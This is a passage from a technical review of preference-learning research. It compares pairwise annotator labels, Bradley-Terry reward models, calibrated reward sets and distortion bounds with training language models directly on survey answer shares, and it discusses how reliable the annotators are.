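No algorithm can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$ for every population, where $M$ is the number of replies. When every pair splits evenly, the safest choice is to give each reply a probability of $1/M$, but one reply may be the favourite of half the population. With ten replies, that favourite would appear 10% of the time instead of 50%.

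The climate question is a much easier case. From labels drawn by share, the algorithm would give the five answers probabilities of 53%, 23%, 9%, 7% and 7%, compared with survey shares of 56%, 24%, 8%, 6% and 6%. The nearer-answer rule, with the gap in the middle of the scale and no don't-knows, leads to 57% for "somewhat good" and 30% for "somewhat bad", compared with 60% and 26% of the respondents who gave an opinion. The two rules differ on whether "very good" beats "very bad", but under both, the algorithm's probabilities are within about four points of the survey shares. The limits stay close to the real shares because one answer clearly leads.

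### Films, colours and written replies

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 pairwise comparisons in each of 50 runs. They then simulated 1,000 rankings of ten colours, sampled 10,000 comparisons from them, and used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer ten versions of the question "what is your favourite colour?"

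A final test used 52,000 general prompts and two groups of simulated evaluators, which made up 80% and 20% of the population. In one version, one group preferred replies written for a schoolchild and the other preferred replies written for a PhD student. In the second version, one group preferred friendly replies and the other preferred unfriendly ones. GPT-4.1 wrote the replies and later classified the trained model's replies.

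The table gives the win rate against either a random choice of film or the model before training. It also gives $\alpha$, which would be 1 if every reply got at least its full share.

| Task | Method | Win rate | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Kim and colleagues | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Films | RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Films | NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |
| Colours | Kim and colleagues | 0.616 | 0.088 |
| Colours | DPO | 0.857 | 0.000 |
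| Expertise | Kim and colleagues | 0.761 | 0.143 |
| Expertise | DPO | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Style | Kim and colleagues | 0.840 | 0.501 |
| Style | DPO | 0.848 | 0.379 |

The film results support the theory. The average limit was 0.189, which guarantees an $\alpha$ of about 0.26 for 20 films, and the algorithm reached almost twice that. Its win rate was lower, as one would expect from a method that gives minority favourites some probability.

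The colour results are much weaker than they look, because the trained model's $\alpha$ of 0.088 is worse than chance. A model that picked one of the ten colours at random would have an $\alpha$ of at least 0.1, since no colour can be the favourite of more than 100% of people. For similar simulated rankings with at least as many alternatives, Kim and colleagues calculate that the ideal algorithm guarantees 0.336 on average, so most of the shortfall must come from the training.

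A second oddity involves a setting that gradually moves the algorithm towards the majority's choice by multiplying each $u_i$ by $e^{\beta u_i}$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO.) Raising it from 0 to 1 can change a colour's ideal probability by a factor of at most 2.7, which is too little to account for the fall in $\alpha$ from 0.088 to 0.0003. Kim and colleagues nevertheless take the fall as confirmation that the setting controls the trade-off.

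Because the expertise and style tests have only two kinds of reply, the votes determine the shares, and an ideal algorithm would have an $\alpha$ of 1. If the smaller group is the underserved one, an $\alpha$ of 0.143 means that its kind of reply appeared about 3% of the time instead of 20%. Kim and colleagues attribute the small differences between settings to noise in GPT-4.1's classifications, and describe the results as initial evidence.

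### What a Bradley-Terry model recovers

Most preference training fits one score per reply, assuming the Bradley-Terry model holds, rather than estimating limits on shares. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what those scores mean when the model doesn't hold.

They start from the conditional preference distribution, which is the fraction of the time that one reply wins when a given pair comes up. Write $q_{ij}$ for that fraction and $c_{ij}$ for how often the pair occurs. For a single prompt, their result is that the usual loss equals

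$$\text{constant} + \sum_{\{i,j\}} c_{ij}\; \text{KL}\big(q_{ij} \,\|\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big)$$

where KL measures the gap between the real win rate and the one that the scores predict. If some set of scores reproduces all the win rates, training with enough data finds it. Otherwise training finds the closest approximation, and common pairs count for more in deciding what is closest. This is why, under the nearer-answer rule, the ranking of "very good" and "somewhat bad" depended on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contained.

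More data can't eliminate prediction error when no set of scores can reproduce the win rates. Pukdee and colleagues simulated comparisons among 16 items, then altered the win rates so that no scores could reproduce them but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about equally close to the best-fitting scores in both cases, but the average error in the predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data.

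They also identify a way to build pairs that a single set of scores can always fit, which is to draw the winner from one distribution and the loser independently from another. The correct score for a reply is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. Drawing the winner by share and the loser at random meets this condition once ties are removed, which is why a single set of scores could fit those labels exactly.

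PLURAL doesn't meet the condition, because a language model writes each losing position to oppose the winning one. Pukdee and colleagues treat such dependence as a warning sign, and give the example of a winning reply made by editing the losing one. The dependence doesn't prove a bad fit, since pairs that don't meet the condition can still produce win rates that a set of scores reproduces.

A perfect fit doesn't mean the scores describe the population. Three equal scores exactly reproduce the even splits of both the polarised population and the mixed one.

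### Several reward functions instead of one

One could also keep the disagreement by fitting several reward functions, each with its own consistent ordering of the replies. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give each function a weight and call the set pairwise calibrated if the weights match the annotators' votes. If 70% of annotators prefer one reply to another, the functions that prefer it should have a total weight of 70%. One can then train a model on each function and, to get varied answers, pick a model at random according to the weights.

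Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with exactly known votes. But an approximately calibrated set can be small, because the number of functions needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows only as $1/\varepsilon$. Halpern and colleagues build the set one function at a time, training each new function on the disagreement that the earlier ones leave unexplained.

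The experiments used four datasets with several judgments per pair, three from human annotators and one from model-based scores. On prompts outside the training data, a set of two to four functions matched the votes better than any single function that always sides with one reply could. This is weak evidence for using a set, since a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70–30 split. The stronger argument is that a set offers several coherent viewpoints, and the functions did rank replies differently from one another.

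Calibration still doesn't determine how often the system should give B. Two equally weighted functions with the orderings ABC and CBA match the even splits perfectly, and so do six equally weighted functions with all six orderings. The pair would never produce B, while the six would produce it a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues prefer small sets, partly because they take less compute to run, and here that preference would remove B from the answers.

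Pairwise labels can't show what share of people would choose each reply first. Recovering those shares would take rankings or choices from larger sets of replies. A multiple-choice survey question already asks for a choice from a larger set, so its answers contain first-choice shares that annotators' pairs don't. A researcher who converts the answers into pairs without recording the conversion rule loses that information.

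### How much people care

Neither pairwise labels nor survey shares directly record how much the outcome matters to each person. Two respondents who tick the same box count equally, even if one would hate the opposite reply and the other would hardly notice. A scale from "very bad" to "very good" measures how extreme an opinion is, not how much someone minds hearing a different one.

Suppose 20% of users value reply X at 1 and reply Y at 0, while the other 80% value Y at 0.1 and X at 0. Average satisfaction is 0.20 if every user gets X and 0.08 if every user gets Y, yet 80% of users would choose Y in a survey. A model that matched the survey by giving Y 80% of the time would average about 0.10, and a model that DPO had trained to always give the majority answer would average 0.08.

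Annotators might do slightly better here, because people with a weak preference often choose almost at random. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model this by giving each person their own Bradley-Terry model. Someone who values one reply more than another by an amount $d$, on a scale from 0 to 1, picks it with probability $\sigma(\kappa d)$, where $\kappa$ ($\beta$ in the paper) measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With $\kappa = 5$, the 20% pick X 99% of the time and the 80% pick Y only 62% of the time, so X wins half the comparisons. A survey loses even this limited information about preference strength if people with weak preferences answer as reliably as people with strong ones.

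Distortion is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that a method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

even with unlimited people. That is 1.08 for $\kappa = 1$ and 2.5 for $\kappa = 5$. Their proof uses a population like the one above but with many replies, where every pair splits evenly and nothing in the votes identifies the reply that a minority cares about intensely.

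NLHF achieves this bound, but RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in the analysis, do not. Without a limit on how far the model may move from its reference model, their distortion is at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, which is twice the optimum. With such a limit, their distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$.

This can happen, for example, with three replies, F, G and H, and $\kappa = 5$. Three percent of the population values F at 1 and the others at 0. The remaining 97% values H at 1, G at 0.2 and F at 0. H appears 150 times as often as F or G in the data, so nearly all the evidence about F and G comes from comparisons with H. F wins 3.6% of those and G wins 3.2%, so F gets the higher score, although G would win 71% of direct comparisons with F. If the reference model hardly ever produces H and the trained model must stay fairly close to it, training can only shift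 probability between F and G. It raises the probability of F, which has an average satisfaction of 0.03, at the expense of G, which has 0.19.

This failure can occur only when no single set of scores reproduces the win rates. Labels drawn in proportion to each answer's share of survey responses therefore avoid it, but labels that favor the answer nearer to a respondent's own could suffer from it. Both kinds of label still omit how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

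The result means that a large preference dataset and successful DPO training don't guarantee average satisfaction close to the best possible, even when every annotator follows the model. The typical loss may still be small. The result also assumes that one person's 0.5 is worth the same as another's, and someone who thinks each person's opinion should count equally may not want to maximise average satisfaction.

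Real ratings suggest smaller losses. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then used held-out ratings to measure satisfaction. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under a method that can give different groups different mixes. They could measure the loss only because participants had rated every coffee, which showed how strong their preferences were. Answer shares don't contain that information.

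## Training on survey percentages without making pairs

A researcher who knows what share of respondents chose each answer to a question can train a model on those shares directly. The prompt contains the question with lettered answer options, and the loss compares the model's probability for each letter with the share of respondents who chose that answer. Because no answer is marked as preferred over another, the researcher doesn't need a rule to infer preferences that respondents never expressed. GDPO's calibration loss works this way on belief tokens, alongside a second loss that uses pairs. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) uses only the shares, to predict how groups of Americans will answer a poll.

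### The loss for one question

Write $p_H(a \mid q,g)$ for the share of group $g$ that gave answer $a$ to question $q$, and $p_\theta(a \mid q,g)$ for the model's probability of that answer. The loss is the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over questions and groups:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[\sum_a p_H(a \mid q,g)\, \log \frac{p_H(a \mid q,g)}{p_\theta(a \mid q,g)}\right]$$

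Suppose a poll asks whether the government should spend more, the same or less on education, and the answers split 50–30–20. A model that gives the three letters probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% has a loss of

$$0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.3\log\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} = -0.1682 + 0.1216 + 0.1386 = 0.0920$$

The model computes a raw score for each letter, then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient for each score is the model's probability minus the survey share, here +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. A training step therefore lowers the score of "more" and raises the other two. The gradients are all zero only when all three probabilities match the survey.

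If the model drifted to 97–2–1, neglecting the minority answers, the KL loss would rise to 1.08. The loss grows without limit as the model's probability for any answer that people gave approaches zero. Ideal DPO training on labels drawn by share, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference model, would end at 99.4% for "more". The KL loss contains neither $\beta$ nor a reference model, so the starting point affects how fast training reaches the survey shares but doesn't change the target.

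### New questions, new groups and another survey

Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset with 3,229 training questions from 53 waves of the American Trends Panel, Pew's regular survey of US adults. For each question, it gives the percentage of people in each of 22 groups who chose each answer. The groups are defined by traits such as region, education, party or religion. Pairing each question with each group makes about 70,000 examples, and the prompt in each example names one group, such as people living in the South.

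One test set, OpinionQA, has about 500 contentious questions from 14 other waves of the same panel. The other has 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different institution runs. Suh and colleagues also compared the wording of the training questions with OpinionQA's to catch duplicates. Testing on these sets is much stricter than testing on reworded training questions.

The error measure was the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move along the ordered answers and how far. Confusing "very likely" with "somewhat likely" is therefore a smaller error than confusing it with "very unlikely". On OpinionQA, giving every option equal probability produces an error of 0.178. Resampling the human respondents produces 0.031, which is about as low as a prediction could go.

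When prompted with the group's name, Llama-2-7B had an error of 0.173, hardly better than assigning equal probability to every answer. Training reduced its error to 0.106, and that of the much larger Llama-3-70B from 0.138 to 0.094. Across four models, training reduced the error by 32% to 40% compared with the best prompting method, according to the results table (up to 46% according to the abstract), and by 34% to 42% on the GSS.

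The gains extended to groups missing from the training data. SubPOP has no age groups, yet training on it closed about 45% of the gap between the prompted model and the human floor for age groups, compared with 47% for the groups it does include. Orthodox Christians (30%) and people in the "other" race category (28%) gained less. The trained model also used the group's name. Its error rose when the prompt named a different education level from that of the group being predicted, and rose more the further apart the two levels were.

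Even so, more than half of Llama-2-7B's avoidable error remained. A quarter of the data had already produced 72% to 78% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07. If the extra data had to be new questions, that would mean about 80,000 of them, which would take the panel more than 60 years at its current pace.

A side experiment compares majority and proportional labels again, this time without pairs, by training Llama-2-7B on the same questions with different targets.

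| Training target | Error on OpinionQA | Error on the GSS |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most common answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies of each question, answers in proportion to shares | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies, answers in proportion to shares | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Exact shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on the most common answer achieved very little. Training on copies of each answer in proportion to its share did almost as well as training on the shares themselves, as expected, because the two losses have the same gradient apart from rounding. Every gap in the table is smaller than the rounding error Suh and colleagues give, which is 0.01 for 50 copies and 0.005 for 100, although they argue that exact shares win by more than rounding can explain. The practical advantage of exact shares is that one training example replaces a hundred copies.

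### How much of the gain is knowledge of opinions

A model's answer distribution can also get closer to a survey's just by becoming flatter. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama-3.2 1B on the national answer shares from a 1,506-question version of OpinionQA and compared the result with changing the temperature. Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order, so it adds no information about what people think.

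The untrained model had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.22. Using a single temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17, and training reduced it to 0.13 on questions left out of training. On these figures, the single temperature achieved roughly half of the gain from training without any knowledge of opinions. A separate temperature for each question did slightly better than training, at 0.11, but choosing it requires the answer shares the model is supposed to predict.

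Jo then trained on one of eight topics at a time, including religion, gender and the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested on the others. Results improved for nearly every combination of training and test topics. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and training on technology companies helped most with online dating and social media. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how related the topics are. But the general improvement could equally come from flatter probabilities. Comparing each result with a temperature-adjusted model would distinguish the two explanations.

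A second dataset came from the game show Family Feud, where 100 people give short answers to questions such as what people read besides books. There are no options to choose from, so the loss is computed token by token on the answers. On new questions, training reduced the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the people's shares for each answer) by 0.07 to 0.67, which is still a poor match. The model produced none of the human answers for about 30% of questions before training and 20% after.

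As a side effect, training on OpinionQA lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, for almost all of the topics shown, while training on Family Feud raised them. But the Family Feud model, whose training answers were all a few words long, ended about a third of its short stories early and often gave only the setup of a joke ("Why did the scarecrow win an award?"). A one-billion-parameter model probably loses such abilities more easily than a large one, so larger models may not show effects of the same size.

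### The cost of hiding survey answers

Answers about religion or politics can be sensitive, and a model trained on them may leak information about them. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, fine-tuned a model on the average answers of different regions in the World Values Survey. They then simulated an attacker who had the model's parameters and wanted to know which region a record came from. They report that the attack had a high chance of success, but they show this only as a curve and give no number in the text. This leak does little harm because the attack identifies a region, not a person, and the survey's answers are already public. A similar leak from a confidential survey could do more harm.

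Their main experiment reduces a group's answers on each of 94 questions to one label, either the mean, the median or the most common answer. All three discard how the answers were split, and they can differ a lot. If 40% of people choose 1 on a ten-point scale, 25% choose 5 and 35% choose 10, the mean and median are both about 5 and the most common answer is 1. Models predicted the median with the smallest error and the most common answer with clearly the largest. This doesn't mean the median describes a population better, because the choice of label also determines which answer counts as correct, and some labels are easier to guess.

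To protect the labels, Qi and colleagues use randomised response, a technique from 1965 for asking people embarrassing questions. With $K$ possible answers, each label keeps its true value with probability

$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{e^{\epsilon}}{e^{\epsilon} + K - 1}$$

and otherwise changes to one of the other answers at random. The guarantee is that changing one label can make any particular trained model at most $e^\epsilon$ times more or less likely, so a smaller $\epsilon$ means more privacy. With four answers, $\epsilon = 1$ keeps 48% of labels and $\epsilon = 5$ keeps 98%.

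On GlobalOpinionQA, where the model learned from sampled answers, its similarity to the human shares (one minus the JSD) was 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without noise. With noise, it was 0.836 at $\epsilon = 5$ and 0.748 at $\epsilon = 1$. Mild protection therefore barely reduces similarity, but the guarantee at $\epsilon = 5$ still allows changing one answer to alter the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 148. The best score on the World Values Survey task came at $\epsilon = 16$, where the expected number of changed labels among 1,500 is about 0.0005. This is effectively training without noise, so the small lead over the unprotected model (an error of 0.0891 compared with 0.0917) can only be due to chance. Adding noise to the gradients during training worked much worse, with an error of 0.1453 even at an $\epsilon$ above 500.

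The protection is also weaker than $\epsilon$ suggests. Each question appears in 20 rewordings with the same label, and the procedure adds noise to each copy separately. At $\epsilon = 1$ with four answers, the true label appears in about 48% of the copies and each false label in about 17%, so the most common label across the copies is usually the true one.

Adding noise once to each respondent's answer, before computing the shares, would avoid this problem. A true share $p$ would then appear on average as $(1 + (e^\epsilon - 1)p)/(e^\epsilon + K - 1)$, and the researcher could solve for $p$. The estimate would be less precise, however. With 1,000 respondents, four answer options and $\epsilon = 1$, the margin of error on a share of 56% would grow from about three points to about ten.

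### A reward for each output

The KL loss is computed from the probabilities of a few answer letters. This stops working when a model reasons before it answers, because the probability of each final answer is then spread over countless possible chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a reward for each finished output. But a mismatch with the survey percentages can only be measured across many outputs, so it has to be converted into a reward for each one.

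The solution is to sort the outputs into categories, count them and reward each output according to how scarce its category is. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) at Meta derive the reward from a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, where $p$ is the share a category should have and $f$ is the share it has. The reward is how fast the mismatch falls as $f$ rises, up to a constant that is the same for every category. Different measures give different rewards, shown here for categories from the education example.

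| Measure of mismatch | Reward | Target 20%, actual 10% | Target 20%, actual 1% | Target 50%, actual 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared difference | $p - f$ | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.20 |
| Forward KL | $p/f - 1$ | 1.00 | 19.00 | −0.29 |
| Reverse KL | $\log(p/f)$ | 0.69 | 3.00 | −0.34 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | $\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p+f}{2f}$ | 0.20 | 1.18 | −0.08 |

The squared difference barely distinguishes an answer at half its proper share from one whose share is almost zero. The other three respond much more strongly to the second case.

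Kulkarni and colleagues tested the rewards on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but not on opinions. In one task, the model had to name one of five equally correct things, such as an ocean. Forward KL fitted best in all sixteen comparisons on this task, and the squared difference came last in fourteen. Other tasks added a reward for correct answers to maths and programming problems, with a mix of five natural or programming languages as the target. Reverse KL fitted best in five of six cases. Matching the target lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with rewarding correctness alone, which had let the model drift towards a single language.

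A category that doesn't appear among the sampled outputs can't earn a reward, and in some runs a wanted category falls below 2%. This is a serious limitation for surveys, because a model that gave an answer exactly 6% of the time would produce no example of it in 37% of batches of 16 outputs.

*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the squared-difference reward to OpinionQA, also with a Qwen3-4B model. Each prompt describes one real respondent by up to twelve traits, and the model reasons and then answers as that person. The method, DVR, compares the model's answers with those of the demographic groups the respondent belongs to. If 60% of Republicans said yes and the model has been saying yes for 80% of them, a "yes" earns −0.2 and a "no" earns +0.2. For ordered answers, a cumulative version also accounts for how close the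 answers are to each other. Because the same question rarely appears twice in a batch, DVR keeps a running average of the model's recent answer frequencies. An answer that matches the respondent's real one earns an additional reward of 1.

The table gives accuracy for individual respondents and the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the groups' shares. The last measure is the correlation between how groups differ from the overall population in the model's answers and how they differ in the survey. Each cell gives the result for questions seen in training, followed by the result for new questions.

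| Method | Accuracy | Divergence | Correlation of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shares for everyone | 0.464 / 0.513 | 0.007 / 0.006 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Untrained model | 0.399 / 0.515 | 0.169 / 0.120 | 0.22 / 0.23 |
| Forward KL loss | 0.472 / 0.459 | 0.008 / 0.031 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 0.516 / 0.535 | 0.104 / 0.103 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| DVR | 0.524 / 0.531 | 0.068 / 0.088 | 0.33 / 0.33 |

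Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, DVR reduces the divergence by 34.5% on familiar questions and 14.6% on new ones, and accuracy hardly changes. The KL loss still fits the shares far better, but so does the baseline in the first row, which predicts the nation's shares for everyone. On new questions, this baseline uses the true national shares, which no real method would have. Because groups differ so little on most questions, a low divergence is almost no evidence that a model has learned the differences.

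A difference in set-up probably explains why the KL model correlates poorly when Suh and colleagues' model did respond to the group in the prompt. Suh and colleagues name one group and train on that group's shares. Ma and colleagues describe a whole person but train on the shares of one of that person's groups, picked at random, without telling the model which. The model can at best learn the average over all of the person's groups, which shrinks the effect of party, for example, to a small fraction of its real size.

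DVR has a weakness of its own on questions with two unordered answers. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples eight outputs per prompt and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. If a Republican really said yes, "yes" earns 0.8 in the example above and "no" earns 0.2. After rescaling, these have the same effect as the 1 and 0 of the accuracy reward, so the distribution reward changes nothing on such a question until the model is more than 50 points off. It can have more effect when there are three or more answers, because it also ranks the wrong ones. This weakness may partly explain why DVR remains so far from the survey.

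### Matching stances in open-ended replies

An assistant's users mostly read prose, so *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) sets a target for the stance a reply takes. The reason for the target is an experiment in which Dierking and colleagues trained models on one side of everyday dilemmas, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group. The models soon took that side by default, and with more training they stopped taking the other side even when told to. On most questions where this happened, they also failed to recognise which answer belonged to which side, though the experiment doesn't establish that one failure caused the other. Labels that always favour the majority are also one-sided, so they may make a model worse at voicing a minority view even when a user asks for it.

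Their remedy adds a term to the usual objective of reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model. Let $s_\pi$ be the distribution of stances in the model's replies and $q$ the target. With $\beta$ again as the strength of the penalty and $\gamma$ as the weight of the new term, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \gamma\,\text{KL}(s_\pi \,\|\, q)$$

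If training without the last term would produce stance $k$ with probability $s_0(k)$, the solution gives it a probability proportional to

$$s_0(k)^{1-\alpha}\, q(k)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma}$$

If reward alone would lead to a 95–5 split and the target is 56–44, setting $\gamma = \beta$ gives 83–17 and $\gamma = 9\beta$ gives 63–37. The relative probabilities of replies that take the same stance are the same as under reward alone.

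Stance-distribution matching uses one language model to decide which prompts raise the issue and another to place each reply on a scale between the two sides. It pools these ratings over all relevant prompts because estimating a distribution for each prompt would take too many samples. Dierking and colleagues argue that the overall mix is what matters to a population of users. With survey data, however, pooling loses much of the information about individual questions. In a country evenly divided on both strikes and boycotts, a model could reach a 50–50 mix by always supporting strikes and always opposing boycotts.

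The evaluation so far is preliminary. In two settings with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a reward pushed replies to one side of one value, while stances on a second value moved closer to a target. The developers chose that target, but survey percentages could be used instead.

### What only pairs can teach

Training directly on survey percentages preserves the share of every minority answer. In the climate question, the 6% who said "very good" count for 6% in every update, whereas few pairs compare two rare answers. The pairs add no opinion data to make up for this, because the researcher computed their labels from the same percentages.

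Survey percentages can't show a model how to write, and it is unclear whether opinions learned as multiple-choice letters carry over to prose. Jo found no visible change in what the OpinionQA model wrote about the death penalty or universal healthcare, but Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training on multiple-choice answers shifted their models' written replies. Their models were larger, and their target was a single side, which may carry over more easily than a proportion. Neither study tested whether training on a 56–24 split among letters produces the same split in written answers.

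Training still requires pairs when two replies differ in something other than the opinion they express. One reply in favour of a strike may be clear and accurate and another rambling and wrong, but both get the same survey share. Tasks with no list of answers, such as drafting a letter to a landlord or explaining a diagnosis, also require pairs. Simulated labels can't help in these cases because they record only which opinion a reply expresses, so a person or model has to read both replies and label the pair.

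## Simulated labels compared with labels from real people

A simulated label predicts which of two replies people would prefer, using only their opinion on the issue. To test that prediction, researchers have to show the replies to people. The two kinds of label are bound to differ, because annotators notice much more than the opinion a reply expresses and sometimes contradict their own earlier choices. These differences don't always come from flaws in the simulation, since annotators and survey respondents both give unreliable answers.

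### What people reward in a reply

In PRISM, 1,396 participants said how much seven qualities of an AI reply mattered to them and then rated 29,347 replies from 21 language models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compared these stated priorities with the ratings. The questionnaire hadn't asked about length, formatting or refusal language, but these were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as textual signs of the seven qualities were. Information about the individual participant improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what participants in general liked improved them by 1.11 points.

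This is discouraging for simulated labels. PRISM's questionnaire was about AI replies, whereas a survey question about the EU's climate policy is not. In an economics experiment, Ellis and Huang (2026, *Should I State or Should I Show?*) found that people conveyed their preferences better through choices than through written instructions to an AI system, and that two choices were enough to match the instructions. A survey answer falls in between, because the respondent makes a choice, but only among short statements.

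Length and formatting may have little effect on people's preferences. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen replies average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. For *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people each compared the same 30 pairs of replies, in which one reply used headings, bullets and bold type. They preferred the formatted reply in 57% of their 60 verdicts, but 60 verdicts are too few to distinguish that from an even split. Four of the five language models tested as judges preferred the formatted reply 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did, so AI feedback may overstate how much people prefer formatted replies.

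When labels are drawn according to survey answer shares, a reply's formatting doesn't affect its label, but neither does its accuracy. If the replies written for the most common answer happen to be longer, a model trained on these labels with DPO will still learn to write longer replies.

### Choices that change on a second look

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of them. For the 29 comparisons where the first preference had been only slight, the rate was 59%, which choosing at random could easily produce. Many of those choices were probably close to ties, which a chosen/rejected label can't record.

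People who pick the reply they usually prefer 80% of the time would repeat their own choice 68% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If 70% of a population usually prefer one reply, and everyone picks their usual preference 80% of the time, annotators would choose the popular reply in $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2$ of their comparisons, or 62%. Simulated labels drawn from the true share of 70% would therefore be more one-sided than the votes they replace.

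Fatigue can make annotators less careful over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) follows three people labelling the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. However, the study covers sentiment labels, not preferences, and one of the three showed only a weak trend.

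Random errors like these largely cancel out in a big dataset. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collects people's preferences about advertising in AI replies and allows ties. Estimates from random halves of its annotations had a reliability of 0.975 when the replies labelled the ads and 0.966 when they didn't, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Errors that annotators share don't cancel out, and splitting the labels into halves can't detect them because both halves contain them. *BA-DPO* (2026) tests DPO on MultiPref, a dataset of real annotators' choices, and on a second dataset in which the researchers planted biases of known size. DPO learned the shared bias in every setting and model. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, names other possible sources of shared error, such as users trusting a faster reply more or voting without reading both replies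 carefully. The paper doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

### Whether an annotation records a preference at all

Preference training assumes that people have a preference between two replies and that the annotation task captures it. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that both assumptions often fail, especially on questions about values.

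Ghafouri and colleagues draw on research into opinion surveys. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question months apart were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording can produce a different preference. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and interpret constructed preferences with caution. They would use pluralistic methods only for genuine preferences, because a model shouldn't represent a disagreement that came from guessing.

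In PRISM, there were 683 cases in which the same person rated nearly the same prompt and reply twice, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, 17% of the ratings on three pairs of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request in different words.

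The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the errors don't simply average out. They leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

The evidence shows that single ratings are unreliable, but it can't show how many annotations express no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of 44 PRISM cases as non-attitudes, but had selected those cases for their inconsistent scores. They also distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by content, so an unstable score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude almost by definition. The 13-point difference may partly be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will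 look consistent. Both datasets also use scores, which can vary without changing which reply a person prefers. Someone who rates a reply 60 one day and 80 the next may prefer it on both days to another that they rate 30 both times.

Disagreement between people should be treated separately from one person's inconsistency. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of MultiPref and another preference dataset in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Labels sampled in proportion to survey responses can preserve this disagreement, whereas many preference datasets reduce it to a single verdict.

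### The same weaknesses in survey answers

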